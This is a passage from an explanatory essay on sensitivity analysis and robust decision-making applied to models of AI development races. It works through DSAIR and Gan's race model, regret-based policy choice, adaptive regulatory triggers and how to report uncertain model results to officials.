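The simplest method is to vary one input at a time between its lowest and highest plausible values while holding the others at their usual values. The results are easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the input that was varied. But this method misses interactions, where changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

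The short DSAIR race has such an interaction. At a speed advantage s of 1.5 and a disaster probability p_r of 0.6, the race is in the dilemma zone. Varying p_r alone from 0 to 1 takes it through all three zones. Varying s alone from 1 to 2 moves the zone's lower boundary from 0 to 0.5 and its upper boundary from 0.67 to 0.83, so the race stays in the dilemma zone throughout. An analyst who varied only one parameter at a time would wrongly conclude that the speed advantage doesn't matter.

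At other disaster probabilities, the speed advantage s matters a great deal. At p_r = 0.1, the race is in the dilemma zone if s is below 1.11 and in the innovation zone if s is higher. At p_r = 0.75, developers choose safety on their own if s is below 1.33; otherwise the race is in the dilemma zone. The speed advantage can change the zone for two thirds of the possible values of p_r.

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, for example by drawing thousands of random combinations. Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to explain why this matters more as the number of inputs grows. If the ranges of three inputs form a cube, moving one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners. It tests only points within a sphere that touches the cube's faces and fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and the tested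 points lie on a few lines inside it.

One-at-a-time analysis is adequate for linear models, in which an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Only about 7% of the models in the review were clearly linear, yet about a third of the sensitivity analyses varied one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that modellers do this because they feel comfortable near their baseline, because models tend to crash when many inputs change at once, and because a full analysis may produce a range of results too wide for anyone to want to publish.

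### When the assumed range decides the answer

Global analysis still requires a range for each input, and in the DSAIR model the choice of range can determine the conclusion. The dilemma zone is 2/(3s) wide. If s is equally likely to take any value between 1 and 2, the zone's average width is (2/3)·ln 2, or about 0.46. If p_r is also equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, about 46% of cases are dilemmas. The table compares this result with those under other assumptions about p_r.

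| Assumed disaster probability | Unsafe work is better for the group | Dilemma | Safety prevails unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| Even spread from 0 to 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Even spread from 0.5 to 1 | 0% | 54% | 46% |
| 0.001 to 1, with each factor of ten equally likely | 80% | 16% | 4% |

Supporters of regulation can cite the first row and opponents can cite the second, using the same equations. The first row puts 90% of cases above a disaster probability of 0.1, though it may look neutral because it allows every possible probability. The last row covers nearly the same range but gives a very different answer, because it treats a probability of one in a thousand as no less plausible than one in two.

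The range also determines which input deserves more research. A common measure is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the exact value of one input. With B/W = 100 and the small terms left out, the group's gain from universal safe work is

50·(1 − s(1 − p_r)).

If p_r ranges from 0 to 1, it accounts for 87% of the variance in this gain, s accounts for 10%, and their interaction for 3%. If p_r ranges only from 0 to 0.2, s accounts for 90% and p_r for 10%. A regulator with money for one study should therefore investigate the speed advantage if p_r is known to be at most 0.2, and the danger if p_r could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

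Saltelli and colleagues therefore recommend an extra check, called sensitivity auditing, for models used in policy. The auditor looks for signs that the modeller inflated or deflated the uncertainty in the inputs to get a convenient spread of results. For a DSAIR model, the auditor would first ask the modeller to justify the upper limit on p_r, whether that is 0.2 or higher.

### Which of Gan's results survive

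Gan's baseline assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Gan also recalibrates the model to a 25% probability:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Gap between racing and the common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
| Racing hurdle, as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
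| Share closed by removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The gap shrinks mainly because there is less risk to remove. The common rule still cuts the probability by 85% in relative terms, compared with 92% before. Racing is more dangerous than the common rule in every case where Gan gives both probabilities, but the difference ranges from 21 to 82 percentage points, so the direction of this result is much more secure than its size.

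The claim that competition for the prize causes most of the danger is less secure. When the full-speed risk is 25%, most of the gap comes, on average, from companies ignoring the hazard they impose on each other. When it is 15%, removing the contest first closes only 35% of the gap. A government that relied on the baseline might concentrate on making leadership less valuable, when making companies liable for shared risks would reduce the danger more.

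The racing speed is also sensitive to the assumed value of a head start. If a head start is worth half as much as in the baseline, companies put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. If it is worth twice as much, they put all the computing power they don't use for safety research into capability, and the probability rises to 81%.

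The calibration fails for takeoff periods under about 13 months because the same total hazard is spread over fewer months, so a company that hurries avoids more exposure. With a nine-month period, the value of a month of delay peaks at a research share of 16% and then declines. A company whose rivals chose 50% would do better either by almost stopping or by racing as fast as possible.

Companies still have an incentive to race in a fast takeoff, despite this calibration failure. When Gan keeps the baseline value of a head start but drops the requirement of a 50% share, companies facing a nine-month takeoff race at the maximum of 95% and finish in seven months, with a 77% probability of catastrophe. The calibration also fails if state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the danger, or if the year-long early pause that Gan uses to set the speed of safety learning would leave the risk above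 about 49%.

Gan varies the inputs one at a time, though each change also alters the fitted parameters. The model's formulas indicate that this can miss the effect of changing two inputs together. In the calibration, a head start can have positive value only if the value of a month, V, exceeds the number of companies times the monthly discount rate. At a full-speed risk of 25%, V is 1.7%. With three companies and Gan's discount rate of 3% a year, the product is 0.75%. Five companies raise it to 1.25%, and a discount rate of 6% raises it to 1.5%, so the condition still holds after either change alone. Both changes together raise it to 2.5%, and the condition fails. At the baseline risk of 75%, V is 8.3%, so the condition holds even with both changes.

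### Changing the model as well as its numbers

Many of the largest disagreements in this field are about model structure. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, point out that a sensitivity analysis can treat the choice of model structure as an input. A modeller can add a switch that selects between equations and vary it along with the numerical parameters.

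Such a switch has a large effect in the DSAIR model. With p_r between 0 and 0.2, 12% of cases are dilemmas if the model averages payoffs per round, but 100% are dilemmas if it adds up each developer's total payoff from a single race. If the model keeps the per-round average but adds losses to outsiders of nine times the prize, 85% are dilemmas. Randomly sampling parameter values in the original equations would not have revealed either result.

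The crucial structural assumption in Gan's model is that safety knowledge grows with time. Without it, even a common rule would not slow development, and the result that held under every change in the table above disappears. Gan's tests support the conclusion that, if people learn to make AI safer by working on it for longer, competing companies will leave them too little time.

Comparing several models can help examine such assumptions, but counting how many agree can mislead. Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's both imply that slowing down can make AI safer, but both also assume that safety improves as time passes. Their agreement therefore provides little independent support for the benefits of delay. A model in which safety research needs better AI to study would be a more useful check than another model with the same assumption.

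Averaging the models' recommendations can be worse than choosing one. Gan's results favour an early pause, while Bostrom's often favour a late one. A pause halfway between them would lose most of the benefit in Gan's model and come too early in Bostrom's. It is more informative to investigate whether a company can safely contain a finished system, since the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions about this.

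Climate researchers have compared model structures more systematically. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) mentions an earlier study that represented uncertainty with three values for each of two parameters in a single model, DICE. The 2026 paper samples different model structures without assigning a probability to each, and finds that policies robust to this uncertainty cut emissions faster. Nobody has shown that AI policy would follow the same pattern. Caution about the climate means cutting emissions sooner, but some AI models imply that delay itself adds danger.

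### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Researchers call a situation deeply uncertain when the people involved can't agree on the right model or on probabilities for its inputs. Even then, they can compare policies. The table shows each developer's payoff per round in the short DSAIR race with B/W = 100 and s = 1.5, leaving out the small terms. In this comparison, a safety rule makes everyone work safely at no enforcement cost. Without the rule, everyone works unsafely in both cases.

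| | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.1 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | 50 | 50 | 50 | 17.5 |
| No rule | 30 | 67.5 | 30 | 20 |

The rule gains 20 if the disaster probability is 0.6 and loses 17.5 if it is 0.1. A regulator willing to use probabilities would adopt the rule if the dangerous case, 0.6, is more than 17.5/37.5, or 47%, likely. The regulator doesn't need an exact probability for that case, since two advisers who put it at 55% and 90% would both support the rule.

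If the advisers' estimates fall on both sides of 47%, the regulator needs another method. The max-min method picks the policy with the best worst case, which here is the rule. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of climate-economy models, warns that this method is often too conservative. With the table's numbers, it would pick the rule even if the dangerous case were only 1% likely, with an average loss of about 17 a round.

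Minimax regret is usually less extreme. A policy's regret in a given case is how much less it achieves than the best available policy would have. The regulator picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In this example that is again the rule, whose largest regret is 17.5, compared with 20 for the alternative.

But the margin is small. If the low-risk case had a disaster probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the rule's largest regret would rise to 21.25, and having no rule would become the minimax-regret choice. Minimax regret doesn't require the regulator to assign probabilities to the cases, but the result still depends on which extreme cases the regulator includes.

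The value judgments behind the table can matter more than the choice of method. If outsiders' loss from a disaster is more than about 2.3 times the prize, the rule is better in both columns, so the advisers don't need to agree on probabilities. They may still disagree about the size of the loss.

RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes robust decision making as a way to stress-test strategies against many plausible futures. Analysts look for the conditions under which a strategy fails, revise the strategy and test it again.

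The DSAIR model is simple enough that one iteration of this process can be computed exactly. Let s range from 1 to 2 and p_r from 0 to 1, and count a policy as failing if it gives developers a payoff more than 10 per round below the alternative's. Having no rule fails in 32% of cases. The safety rule fails in 19%, and in all of those s(1 − p_r) is above 1.2, meaning unsafe work is fast and has a fairly low risk of disaster. An obvious revision is to exempt products with a disaster probability below 0.2. If regulators can identify these products reliably, the revised rule fails in only 5% of cases.

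These percentages are mainly useful for showing where a policy is weak. In this example, the safety rule's main weakness is fast, low-risk products, so officials need a reliable test for such products before they grant exemptions. The percentages are not probabilities of failure, because counting cases treats every case as equally likely, which brings back the problem of the range.

### Rules that respond to signals

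A regulator can also adopt a rule now and commit to changing it if specific evidence appears. Suppose the regulator oversees a long series of similar races and learns after a quarter of them whether p_r is 0.6 or 0.1. Its largest regret is 17.5 if it keeps the safety rule permanently and 20 if it never adopts one. If it starts with the rule and lifts it when the risk proves low, its largest regret falls to a quarter of 17.5, or about 4.4. If it starts without a rule and adds one when the risk proves high, its largest regret falls to a quarter of 20, or 5.

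The evidence is hard to get because nobody observes how often unsafe work causes disasters if every developer works safely. People learn quickly when developers are free to work unsafely. If the higher and lower risks are equally likely at first, and four unsafe developers in a row finish their races without a disaster, the chance that the risk is the higher one falls to about 4%. But if it is the higher one, the first unsafe developer has a 60% chance of a disaster. This may be an acceptable way to learn about products that harm only their makers, but not about disasters that nobody can undo. Evidence about those has to come from tests, audits and minor incidents.

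Pauses also have to come early. In Gan's model, a year-long pause does more harm than good if it begins more than about a month after capability reaches the halfway point. A law that triggered a pause at half capability would therefore give officials about a month to verify the signal and act. The trigger would have to be a milestone that companies reach much sooner, when the danger is still small and the case for a pause looks weakest.

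### The argument from complexity theory

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that this difficulty is typical of complex systems, in which many parts interact and small changes can have large effects. They find the same features in AI. New abilities can appear abruptly as developers scale up their models, one flawed model can spread its errors to every product built on it, and a failure in one network can bring down others that depend on it. By the time people understand such a system, it may be too late to intervene effectively, as in the Collingridge dilemma.

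They conclude that regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, keep revising their rules, and accept a lower standard of evidence for acting. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results. Their main analogy is a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when people know the least about it.

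Much of the argument depends on how costs grow. Kolt and colleagues say the costs of waiting often multiply, while those of acting early often only add up. Suppose harm starts at 1 and doubles every month, and a precaution costs 5 a month. Waiting four months saves 20 and adds 15 in harm, so waiting is better. Waiting a year saves 60 and adds 4,095 in harm, so a 1.5% chance of such harm would be enough to justify acting now rather than in a year.

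This argument is good when there is evidence that harm compounds, as when a flaw spreads through connected systems. Without such evidence, it would justify precautions against almost any imagined harm that doubles. If the harm in the example levelled off at 100, its chance would have to be above 61% to justify the precaution. The losses from a precaution can compound too, if it delays a technology that speeds up other research. Kolt and colleagues partly address this by asking regulators to consider how interconnected a system is, but they leave the details to future work.

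Their case for adaptive rules also has an internal tension. If dangerous abilities appear abruptly and unpredictably, regulators may get no useful signal beforehand. As AI becomes less predictable, a government gains less from planning to respond and has to rely more on precautions already in place.

Kolt and colleagues examined four existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act and China's interim rules for generative AI, and found that all of them provide for revision but none specifies what information would prompt it. For instance, the EU can add uses of AI to its high-risk list, but it is unclear what it would have to learn first. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in this, since detailed triggers can't anticipate everything and an open standard leaves room for judgment. The drawback is that companies with money at stake can always argue that the evidence isn't yet sufficient. Governments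 could name a few events that automatically start a review but leave its outcome open.

Someone also has to watch for those events. *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* (LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues) supports a proposal for a global AI observatory that would keep a database of incidents and identify the thresholds at which risk becomes unacceptable. It also warns that policymakers who panic about a new ability may regulate it in a way that locks in its more dangerous aspects, and this warning applies to early action in general.

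### What robustness can't provide

Advocates of these methods sometimes promise too much. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests generating thousands of AI governance scenarios and designing policies that can do well "almost regardless of what actually comes to pass". It would combine robust decision making with signposts, observable events that trigger prepared changes of plan.

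One objection is that no useful plan is robust to everything. The DSAIR table supports this, since the safety rule does worse than no rule when the risk is low and better when it is high. Preparing a separate response for every case avoids this problem only if officials can tell the cases apart in time and afford all the preparations. According to the proposal itself, secrecy may hide signposts until people have to react, and preparing for many scenarios is expensive.

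A large number of scenarios can also give false comfort, because they all come from the same model. The proposal was prompted by a bad surprise in 2016. People had been debating whether anyone could contain a powerful AI, and then they learned of the founding of OpenAI, which, as they understood it, did not intend to try. However many scenarios it generated, a simulation written in 2015 could have included that event only if its builder had thought of such a company. The proposal acknowledges a related risk that if several think tanks adopt the same base model, they may all fail in the same way.

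The objection refutes the promise of a plan that works in all futures, but a plan with a list of its failure conditions is still more useful than one presented as having none. In the DSAIR example, stress-testing revealed which products made the safety rule fail, and one exemption removed most of the failures. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes the case for these methods on similar grounds. He argues that experts and officials are sure to be surprised, so analysts should use several models, keep learning, and work out solutions with the people affected.

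### Reporting results to officials

Officials rarely see the analysis behind a model's headline number. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Modellers told the British government to expect 510,000 deaths if it did nothing, a figure that looks accurate to two digits. But when they varied just one parameter, their estimates ranged from 410,000 to 550,000.

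They ask modellers to follow five principles, all of which apply to models of AI:

- **Assumptions.** Modellers should vary everything uncertain at the same time, including the equations, and publish the results. When some of the paper's authors did this for forecasts of irrigated land, the estimates varied more than fivefold.
- **Complexity.** Extra detail can add more error than it removes. A model of the nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain had 286 sub-models, but one crucial quantity, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. A detailed simulation of AI companies has the same weakness if its disaster rate is a guess.
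- **Framing.** A model reflects the interests and values of its builders, who should say so. In a race model, this means stating whose gains and losses count as welfare.
- **Consequences.** A precise number can crowd out other estimates and considerations that nobody can quantify. Thought experiments are useful, but officials should not treat them as predictions.
- **Unknowns.** Modellers should state what they don't know, even when an official would prefer a number.

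By these standards, a briefing that said "a common rule would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%" would misrepresent Gan's results, even though both numbers are in the paper. A fairer version might read:

In a model of three competing companies, a common limit on research lowers the probability of catastrophe, compared with racing, by 69 percentage points if full-speed development carries a 75% risk and by 21 points if it carries a 25% risk. Both risk figures are judgments. The benefit disappears if safety knowledge does not grow with time. The limit would also delay AI by several years, and the model does not count what consumers would lose.

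This version is longer and harder to quote, but an official can see which assumptions to ask other experts about, and the decision stays with the official. Saltelli and colleagues warn that politicians can use a model to avoid accountability for their own choices, and that experts sometimes have to refuse to help. They commend the epidemiologist Anthony Fauci for telling a politician that "there is no number-answer to your question". A modeller should give the same reply to a minister who asks for the true value of p_r.
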